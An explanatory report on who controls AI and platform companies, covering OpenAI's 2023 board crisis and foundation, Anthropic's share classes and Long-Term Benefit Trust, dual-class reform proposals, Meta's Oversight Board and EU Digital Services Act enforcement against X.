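Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

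The directors could have kept control of OpenAI and its existing models, but the people able to build new ones would then have worked for Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

An outside law firm later reviewed the episode. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the firm found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and people still dispute what happened.

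If the review is right, the crisis tested whether directors can remove a popular chief executive when staff and investors want him to stay, not whether a board can stop a dangerous product. The board made its task harder by explaining so little. Directors who could have named a specific deception or danger might have kept more staff on their side, so the case is weak evidence that such dismissals always fail.

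### Musk's suit over OpenAI's purpose

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued to hold it to its original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the mission for which OpenAI had accepted donations and then profiting, which they denied.

A nine-person jury in Oakland took two hours to decide, after a three-week trial, that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk promised to appeal (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

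The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore neither clears OpenAI's founders nor confirms the accusation. It suggests that donors cannot be relied on to protect a charity's purpose, since they may sue late or, like Musk, own a competitor. State attorneys general have had more influence on OpenAI's structure.

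### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the equity. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a stronger power than Twitter's Trust and Safety Council ever had, and it should be harder to abolish because OpenAI accepted it in an agreement with a state official.

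The weak point is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so the people who should supervise a decision may already have taken part in it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the arrangement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she doubts that directors with both roles can ignore the potential profits.

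The foundation's stake gives it a reason to care about those profits. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that the charity would do more good with that money than by holding back the model.

OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between its foundation's board and its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Kolter can therefore oppose a launch without having approved the sales plan that depends on it. But two people cannot outvote a board, and outsiders cannot easily tell how the other directors behave. Aprill notes that the law requires such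 organisations to publish little about their governance.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel". Anthropic has five classes of stock, three of which carry no claim on profits and exist only to distribute power.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
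| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

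The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, so they keep their majority however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Meta, by contrast, has to issue nonvoting stock to protect Mark Zuckerberg's majority.

The votes of Anthropic's seven founders far exceed their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%.

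Under Bebchuk and colleagues' agency-cost formula, that pledge would raise the loss the founders would accept for a private benefit from about nine times that benefit to 49 times. But the formula assumes nobody can remove the controller, and Anthropic's trust chooses a majority of the people who could dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic created the trust because it thought becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors answerable to the public. The trust's powers grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and this number was set to rise to two and eventually three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

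The trust appoints four of the seven seats, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of those appointments needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own authority, one short of a majority.

The trust can also lose its majority when seats are vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, such as a three-to-three vote on releasing a model, unless he had a conflict of interest.

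### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders can use their 50.1% only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of Class A votes are in favour, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40. The proposal passes, as it would have on the Class A votes alone.

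This differs from SpaceX, where Elon Musk can settle a shareholder vote alone. Dario Amodei would need three of the other six founders to agree with him. The group can also carry on if one member falls ill, loses interest or becomes reckless.

Seven founders can still share the same blind spots. They chose to work together, two of them are siblings, and all have staked their reputations on the same company. Sharing control therefore protects better against one person's impulses or absence than against a mistaken belief that most of the group holds.

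The protection also weakens as founders leave, because fewer people make a majority. It takes four of seven members, three of five, or two of three. If the Amodeis were among the last three, the two of them could direct the share. The arrangement ends only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Public shareholders would then decide the elections for the three seats the trust does not fill. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust would keep its seats because its share has no expiry date.

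### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees hold no equity in the company.

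Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee, which she may do because Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. The notice gives her a chance to object to an appointment but not the power to veto it.

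A board that chooses its own successors can stay independent of shareholders for decades, but nobody outside it can vote out trustees who become passive or too friendly with management. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls selecting five such trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is best known for work on the safety of AI models. Still, their main task is to choose directors, and a good judge of people could do that well without knowing how to test a model. The directors need either that knowledge or the confidence to insist on hearing from people who have it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug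 company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Sources also disagree about how firmly the trust can hold its position. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said shortly before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can check the founders only as long as employees do not side with them.

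### A launch that safety staff oppose

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a new model next week, but the company's safety staff believe it could help someone make a biological weapon.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the model and recommend safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, Altman or someone he designates then makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. The staff's best chance of stopping the release would be to persuade the foundation's safety committee, which could halt it directly. If Altman defied the committee, the commercial board could dismiss him, and the foundation could replace any directors who refused to do so.

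Anthropic's staff would have to take more steps to stop such a release. Frazier has seen nothing in the prospectus that requires management to defer to the board on the decision. The directors could still stop the release, because a Delaware board has authority over the company's business, but someone would have to tell them about the problem and persuade a majority.

The trustees could not halt the launch themselves. Anthropic says in its filing that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company and replace the directors they elected. If one of those directors voted with the three other directors and the launch was approved four to three, the trust could replace that director and reverse the majority, but the model might already be in use by then.

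The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives two examples from the pre-listing charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is neither, so the trustees might learn of the dispute only if a director or an employee told them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the ordinary release decision? | The chief executive or a person he designates | Management, with no clear rule on when the board must decide |
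| Who can order a halt? | The foundation's safety committee or the commercial board | A majority of the board |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The commercial board | The board |
| Who can replace those directors? | The foundation, for all seats | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Can the safety staff veto a launch? | No | No |

OpenAI is better set up to stop a single launch quickly, because a committee partly separate from the business can act without removing anyone. Anthropic divides the power to choose directors more widely, which matters more in a long dispute over who should run the company. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, neither company's chief executive can block his own dismissal with his shareholder votes.

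### What the companies promise in writing

A company could settle many of these questions in its safety framework, an AI developer's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

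The risk governance score combined board-level oversight with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use in the industry on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. That was the largest such gap in the study, and it suggests that a lack of workable examples does not explain the companies' weak promises on governance.

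Independent oversight was especially rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check on the board's behalf whether managers follow their own rules. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but commitments worded this vaguely are hard to violate.

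The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They can also miss safeguards that a company has promised elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's commitment on its safety committee's power to halt a release is in its memorandum with California. But a written rule helps an employee who objects to a launch, because the employee knows whom to approach and can cite the rule if a manager refuses to listen.

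### Whether the directors could make a decision hold

Anthropic's trust could one day face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. If the four directors elected by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected, the founders could not reverse the decision through the general vote, which elects only three directors. But they could threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, just as OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. The trust would still have its board majority, but the company might lose the people who make it valuable.

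Employees might also side with the board. In 2023 OpenAI's board removed their chief executive for a reason it would not explain. Employees would have much more reason to support a board that acted on their own warning about a specific danger. Their support would matter less if AI systems had taken over most of their work.

Halting one release is also less disruptive than dismissing the chief executive. The chief executive keeps the job, employees keep their shares, and a rival has less chance to hire the whole company. OpenAI's safety committee may therefore be able to stop a release even in circumstances where another attempt by a board to dismiss Altman would fail. The committee would still have to be willing to stop a launch that many of the foundation's own directors wanted.

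Directors of either company could face financial pressure. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale, according to Zinner, so it could survive a delayed product more easily than a company that needs new investors every few months. But it had about $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year of September 2026, part of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing. A halt long enough to reduce sales substantially would make those bills harder to pay.

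Some of the companies that supply this computing are also shareholders. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, in shares that carry almost no votes. Suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to influence Anthropic's decisions. However, a supplier can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did in 2023 when its offer of jobs helped decide who ran OpenAI.

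## Proposals to limit founder votes and strengthen boards

The people who ran OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to divide control. Most reformers want rules that would also bind founders who don't want to. Such rules could come from Congress, state corporate law, the stock exchanges, or investors who refuse to buy shares without them.

### Ending extra votes after a set time

A time-based sunset turns founders' high-vote shares into ordinary ones a set number of years after a company goes public. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, has petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require this within seven years of a company going public. The council told SpaceX in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that the extra votes could last longer only if each class of shareholders agreed.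 Public shareholders could therefore refuse a founder's request for more time.

In 2017, Bebchuk and Kastiel made the main argument for sunsets, which end founders' extra voting power after a set time. As National Law Review summarises it, a founder's advantage in knowledge fades with time, while the harm from entrenchment grows.

Most chief executives leave before a sunset could affect them. Aran and colleagues found time-based sunsets at 37 of their 79 dual-class companies. The average sunset fell 9.6 years after listing, but the median chief executive across all 79 companies left after 5.6 years. Of the 37 companies with sunsets, 21 replaced their chief executive before the sunset, all at least 2.6 years ahead, so the approaching date probably did not prompt the change. Only seven reached the date with the same person in charge. Chief executives left sooner at companies with sunsets, after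 a median of 4.3 years compared with 6.6 at those without, but that difference could be due to chance.

A sunset will therefore seldom change who runs a company, but it can still shift control away from a former chief executive, because those who leave dual-class companies often keep large blocks of votes. It would also limit the power of the few founders who stay. Facebook listed in 2012, so a seven-year sunset would have ended Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019, before the company's heaviest spending on the metaverse.

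A seven-year limit also fits the evidence from Cremers and colleagues, who found that dual-class companies trade at a discount from about the seventh year. But the discount appeared mainly at companies where the gap between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the stock had widened. A seven-year rule would take extra votes from a founder who had kept all their stock, while letting a founder who sold most of theirs in year three keep those votes for four more years. The evidence on value therefore supports a trigger based on the founder's stake at least as well as one based on time.

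### Limits on stakes, votes and nonvoting stock

Under a minimum-stake rule, a founder loses their extra votes if their stake falls below a set share of the company's equity. The American Stock Exchange had a version of this rule from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Bebchuk and Kastiel want regulators to consider reviving it, with an exception if most investors unconnected to the founder vote for one. LinkedIn and Zynga put such a rule in their charters, but companies that do this usually set the minimum very low.

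This proposal has the strongest theoretical support, because the agency-cost formula depends on the controller's equity rather than votes. It would also affect many companies. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 61 dual-class companies in the S&P 1500 index whose controllers could not be outvoted. Only 21% of those controllers owned less than 15% of the equity, but 92% could have sold down to that level and kept control.

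A cap on votes per share raises the stake a founder needs for a majority. At ten votes per share, the limit in Sweden and Denmark when Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote, a founder needs just over 9.1% of the equity. At three votes per share, Italy's limit for private companies, a founder needs more than 25%. A cap would also have to cover powers that do not depend on votes per share. Otherwise, SpaceX's Class B holders could still elect 51% of the directors, and Anthropic's founders could still cast 50.1% of the general vote with a single share.

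Some countries also limit nonvoting stock. Bebchuk and Kastiel reported that Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden banned it, while France capped it at 25% of a company's equity and Germany and Japan capped it at 50%. Meta's planned Class C shares would have made half its stock nonvoting, exceeding the French limit and reaching the German one.

The table applies four of these rules to the founders' present stakes. The figures for the three-vote cap are estimates.

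| Rule | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year sunset | Zuckerberg's extra votes would have ended in 2019 | Musk would drop to about 42% of the votes in 2033 |
| Minimum stake of 15% | Zuckerberg, with 13%, would lose his extra votes | No effect until Musk sold almost two-thirds of his stock |
| Cap of three votes a share | Zuckerberg would have about 31% of the votes | Musk would have about 66% |
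| Cap of ten votes a share | No change | No change |

Musk owns so much of SpaceX that most of these rules would leave him in charge. Even after a sunset, he could win a vote with the support of about a seventh of the other shares.

Disclosure is the mildest proposal. American companies must report how many shares of each class their large holders own, but not how little stock a controller could own and still keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel had to work this out by hand for each company. They want companies to publish the figure every year, along with the controller's total share of the equity and the votes, and an SEC advisory committee endorsed the idea in a 2017 draft. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency in her *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* to make sure that SpaceX clearly explained the risks of its concentrated control. Better disclosure would help investors price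 the shares, but it would give them no power over the founder once they had invested.

### Directors whom outsiders can reject

The Council of Institutional Investors wants at least two-thirds of directors to be independent, even at a controlled company. Bebchuk and Kastiel would at least end controlled companies' exemption from the majority-independent board requirement when the controller owns little of the equity. But Meta and SpaceX already count most of their directors as independent, and each company's founder has enough votes to elect them.

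Outside shareholders would have more influence if some directors also needed their approval. At Meta, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes is enough to elect any director. Under this rule, candidates for those seats would also need a majority of the other 39%. Outside investors still could not choose a director against his wishes, but they could reject one they thought too loyal to him. A disagreement might leave a seat empty for months, so the rule would need a way to break deadlocks.

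A narrower reform would let a founder use extra votes to choose the board but not to decide questions involving the founder's personal gain. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that in Switzerland, extra votes do not count when shareholders decide whether to order a special audit or sue for damages. A similar rule for changes to share classes would have stopped Facebook's 2016 plan for nonvoting stock, which most shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg opposed.

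### What investors asked of SpaceX

On 13 May 2026, three officials responsible for public pension funds in New York and California tried to win several of these reforms by asking for them. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, wrote for funds with more than $1 trillion in assets. They had six demands:

- one vote per share, or a sunset within seven years;
- no rule that made Musk's removal depend on his own consent;
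- a majority-independent board with independent committees, and different people as chair and chief executive;
- no forced arbitration of shareholders' claims;
- no 3% minimum stake for suits on the company's behalf;
- approval of major deals with Musk's other companies by independent directors and by a majority of unaffiliated shareholders.

A week later SpaceX published its registration statement. Tully's *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (2026) reported that it contained every provision the officials had criticised. The Council of Institutional Investors sent its own letter on 9 June. Thirteen state officials and pension investors signed it, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026). SpaceX listed three days later without a sunset provision. One Danish pension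 fund refused to invest, as Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk* reports.

The three officials had little leverage over SpaceX because their funds keep much of their money in index funds, which must buy whatever their index includes. The officials told SpaceX that they expected their funds to become shareholders anyway. The companies that create the indexes were better placed to set conditions.

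The index provider FTSE Russell normally requires the public to hold at least 5% of a company's votes, which still allows a founder to hold 95%. It adopted the rule after consulting investors in 2017, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes Fast Entry Market Consultation Results FAQ*. In May 2026 it decided to admit very large new listings after five trading days. Under the terms in FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), a company can enter below the 5% minimum if a temporary ban on insiders' sales causes the shortfall and the company will meet it within a year. Officials from New York, Illinois and Maryland objected in the NYC Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell Re* (2026). They warned of a "race to the bottom" among index providers and asked whether FTSE Russell would remove a company that failed the test a year later.

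Nasdaq cut the waiting period for the Nasdaq-100 from three months to 15 trading days for large listings, and SpaceX joined the index in July, as Quartz (2026) reported. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) kept its S&P 500 rules, which require a year of trading and a record of profit. Those rules have delayed SpaceX's entry, but neither requirement concerns voting rights, so SpaceX could later qualify with Musk's powers unchanged.

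ISS, the best-known of the proxy advisers that recommend how investors should vote, generally opposes directors at companies with unequal voting rights. It makes an exception for newly listed companies whose unequal rights expire within seven years, according to *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (Weil, 2026). For 2026 it extended the policy to preferred stock, according to *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Its main rival, Glass Lewis, will replace its single set of recommendations with a range of policies for clients in 2027, according to *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (DLA Piper, 2025).

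Such advice cannot change the outcome of a board election at a company like SpaceX, because the founder elects the directors however other shareholders vote. The Council of Institutional Investors also keeps a public list of directors who approved dual-class shares before a listing. Those directors could lose votes at other companies, where they need public shareholders' support.

Campaigners have tried to influence the governance of AI companies before they list. Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, urged investors in its *Investor Brief* (2026) to press OpenAI and Anthropic while the terms of their listings were still open. Anthropic's filing in October nevertheless gave its founders a majority of the general vote with no fixed end date.

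### Willing buyers and the option to stay private

Opponents of mandatory limits argue that companies should be free to offer whatever shares they like. SpaceX disclosed Musk's powers in detail, and investors who disliked them could have bought something else or offered a lower price. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian object to forcing one vote per share on every company regardless of its circumstances or the quality of its leader.

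This argument is convincing for a fund manager who studied the prospectus and chose to buy. It is weaker for someone whose pension fund had to follow an index, or who bought shares before the founder changed the terms, as happened at Meta. It does not apply to users, who never agreed to the founder's voting power.

The better objection is that strict rules may lead founders to keep their companies private. Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs*, argues that critics compare dual-class companies with the wrong alternative. A founder who cannot keep control after listing may not list, and the company then avoids the detailed disclosure that a listing requires. When the office-rental company WeWork announced a dual-class listing in 2019, investors read its filing and questioned the company's value. WeWork withdrew the offering, and its founder, Adam Neumann, had to step down. The blood-testing company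 Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX never went through this process, and both collapsed in fraud.

Three well-known failures cannot show how often private companies go wrong, and Eldar does not claim that private companies perform worse overall. He thinks being public reduces legal violations and scandals only slightly. He argues that a listing exposes businesses that do not work, which is different from exposing products that harm people. Public companies' disclosures can also have gaps. After SpaceX listed, an investor group complained to the SEC that the company had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

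Whether founders would keep their companies private to avoid these limits depends on how badly they need public investors' money. A profitable software company can stay private indefinitely, but an AI company with tens of billions of dollars in computing bills probably cannot, so its threat to do so is less believable. A seven-year sunset on extra votes should also deter fewer founders from going public than an outright ban.

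But none of these rules would have restrained Musk at Twitter. Once he took the company private, exchanges, index providers and proxy advisers had no power over it. A minimum stake doesn't constrain someone who controls a company by buying it, and a sunset on extra votes has no effect on an owner who doesn't need them. Stricter rules for listed companies could even make such purchases more attractive to founders who can afford them.

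### The Tesla pay case and the new state laws

Courts can review a controller's deals even where shareholders cannot outvote the controller. In the 2024 Tesla ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Musk had exercised control over a board that was not independent and that the process behind his pay was unfair. Judges can consider how directors actually dealt with a controller, which a stock exchange's independence test cannot measure.

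When the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025, it neither endorsed nor overturned those findings, as Levine and colleagues told SpaceX. By then, more than seven years had passed since the board approved the pay, and Tesla had moved to Texas, where its shareholders approved a new award worth up to about $1 trillion.

Delaware's 2025 amendments made such cases harder to bring, because a committee's approval is now enough to protect most deals with a controller. The pension officials asked SpaceX to require a shareholder vote as well. SpaceX also chose to set a 3% minimum for shareholder suits on the company's behalf, which Texas law allows but does not require.

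Tesla's move shows the limits of reform by one state, since a company that dislikes a ruling or a new law can ask its shareholders to approve a move to another state, and a controller may have enough votes to decide the outcome. Exchanges also compete for listings. The securities lawyer Joseph Lucoski told Tully that exchanges would never accept terms like SpaceX's from a small company, but accepted them in this case because of Musk's involvement and because the offering was the largest ever. The Council of Institutional Investors has therefore also drafted federal legislation for a seven-year sunset, which companies could not avoid by changing states or exchanges.

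### Which reforms could protect the public

Some proposals would require companies to disclose the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity, let shareholders vote on deals with the founder, or make it easier for shareholders to sue. These measures protect shareholders almost exclusively. They are meant to stop a controller from taking other investors' money, and a product can cause harm without any such transfer.

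Requiring founders to hold a minimum stake in the company could help or harm the public. They would bear more of the financial cost of tilting a platform towards a political cause, but also of holding back a dangerous model.

Sunsets and directors approved by outside shareholders could do more, because they could give someone other than the founder a say in any decision, including one about safety. Open MIC argues that social media companies have already shown how founders shielded from investors cause real-world harm. Investors sometimes have reason to care about such harm, as Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health shows.

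However, that bill came years after the decisions behind it, and a harmful feature can be profitable until then. Investors with more votes might have cut Meta's metaverse budget, which was losing money, but kept the cosmetic-surgery filters, which users wanted. To protect users, directors would also need the power to delay a release and regular access to the staff who test products. None of the pension officials' six demands to SpaceX, which owns X and Grok, concerned product safety.

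## Proposals for companies whose products shape public discourse

A board can serve shareholders well without protecting users or public debate, so other proposals give some power over products to people who represent neither the founder nor the investors, such as outside reviewers, regulators, trustees or randomly chosen citizens. Companies can easily let these people comment, but making their decisions binding is much harder when the founder can rewrite the company's rules and dismiss its staff.

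### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta itself set up the best-known outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Its members, who include academics, former journalists and civil society figures, hear appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must obey the board's ruling on each post, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains, but it can refuse recommendations about the rules for its billions of users.

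By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which had decided 20 cases. The board's influence therefore depends mostly on its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* says the board had made 317 recommendations, and that Meta has carried out, is carrying out or says it already follows 74% of them, about 235. The board asks Meta for proof before counting a recommendation as implemented, but the 74% also includes advice Meta says it already followed, where the board changed nothing. The percentage also gives a minor clarification the same weight as a major reform, such as the labels Meta began putting on AI-generated content in 2024. A company could therefore reach 74% while refusing only the most burdensome proposals.

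Meta also funds the board, as Digital Journal notes. The money goes through a trust that Meta started with $130 million in 2019, so the company cannot stop the members' pay during a dispute. But the trust periodically needs new money, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

Meta's Oversight Board has been willing to embarrass the company. In October 2026 it criticised Meta for removing posts about an election in Brazil and about "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Twitter's Trust and Safety Council never had the power to reverse such decisions.

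Meta's Oversight Board could only criticise the company's January 2025 changes to its fact-checking and hateful content policies after they had been announced. In September 2026, while Meta was still planning to test user-written notes in 16 South American countries, the board warned about the risks of abolishing independent fact-checks. FinanzNachrichten.de (2026) reported that the board also saw benefits for free expression. Meta can go ahead whatever the board says, because the board can correct mistakes in how the company applies a policy but cannot stop Mark Zuckerberg from adopting a new one.

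### What European law requires inside a platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, imposes special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of them concern how a company makes decisions. It must:

- assess every year how its design, ranking and moderation could harm elections, public debate, children or basic rights, and do so again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks;
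- take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds;
- pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm;
- give qualified researchers access to data;
- appoint a head of compliance who is independent of the operating departments and reports directly to the company's management body.

Nobody may remove the head of compliance without the management body's approval. This protects the officer from a product manager, or from a chief executive who has an independent board. It offers little protection at a company with one director, who can approve the removal alone.

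The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and it has begun to apply them to ranking. In November 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed, which can show a user one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risk from this repetition. The finding does not depend on whether any of the videos is illegal. A regulator may be the first outsider who can require a company to explain such details of its ranking.

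But each company writes its own risk assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although people could use the chatbot inside X. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the law required X to include it. If the Commission agrees, owners will find it harder to keep a risky product out of the assessment by treating it as a separate service.

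A company can also describe a risk every year without dealing with it. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest this finding, as TikTok can contest the one about its feed.

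Access to data could help outsiders check companies' written statements. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted rules that let approved researchers request platforms' internal data, which might include some of the ranking records missing from X's published code. Progress has been slow, and officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help get the first requests started, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

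### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It was the first time the EU had found a company in breach of the DSA, according to the Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence for each of the three breaches.

| Breach | Fine | Part of the evidence |
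|---|---|---|
| Check marks that misled users about who had verified an account | €45 million | Human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application |
| An inadequate public archive of advertisements | €35 million | Each report took 3 minutes 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty |
| Obstacles to researchers' access to public data | €40 million | X had rejected 95.8% of applications as of May 2024 |

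The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) names Elon Musk personally. The Digital Services Act places duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. X argued that its provider was only the Irish subsidiary that runs the platform in Europe. The Commission found that the provider is the whole economic unit behind the service, which can include a controlling shareholder. It reasoned that a subsidiary that merely follows instructions cannot comply with the law unless the people giving the instructions also comply.

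To hold the companies in the chain liable, the Commission relied on competition law, under which a parent is presumed to control a wholly owned subsidiary unless it proves otherwise. For Musk, it cited his control of X's parent companies and his own posts. He had announced the new check marks in one, and another suggested that he was involved in ending free access to data. The Commission therefore made him jointly and severally liable with three companies, so it can demand the full €120 million from any of the four.

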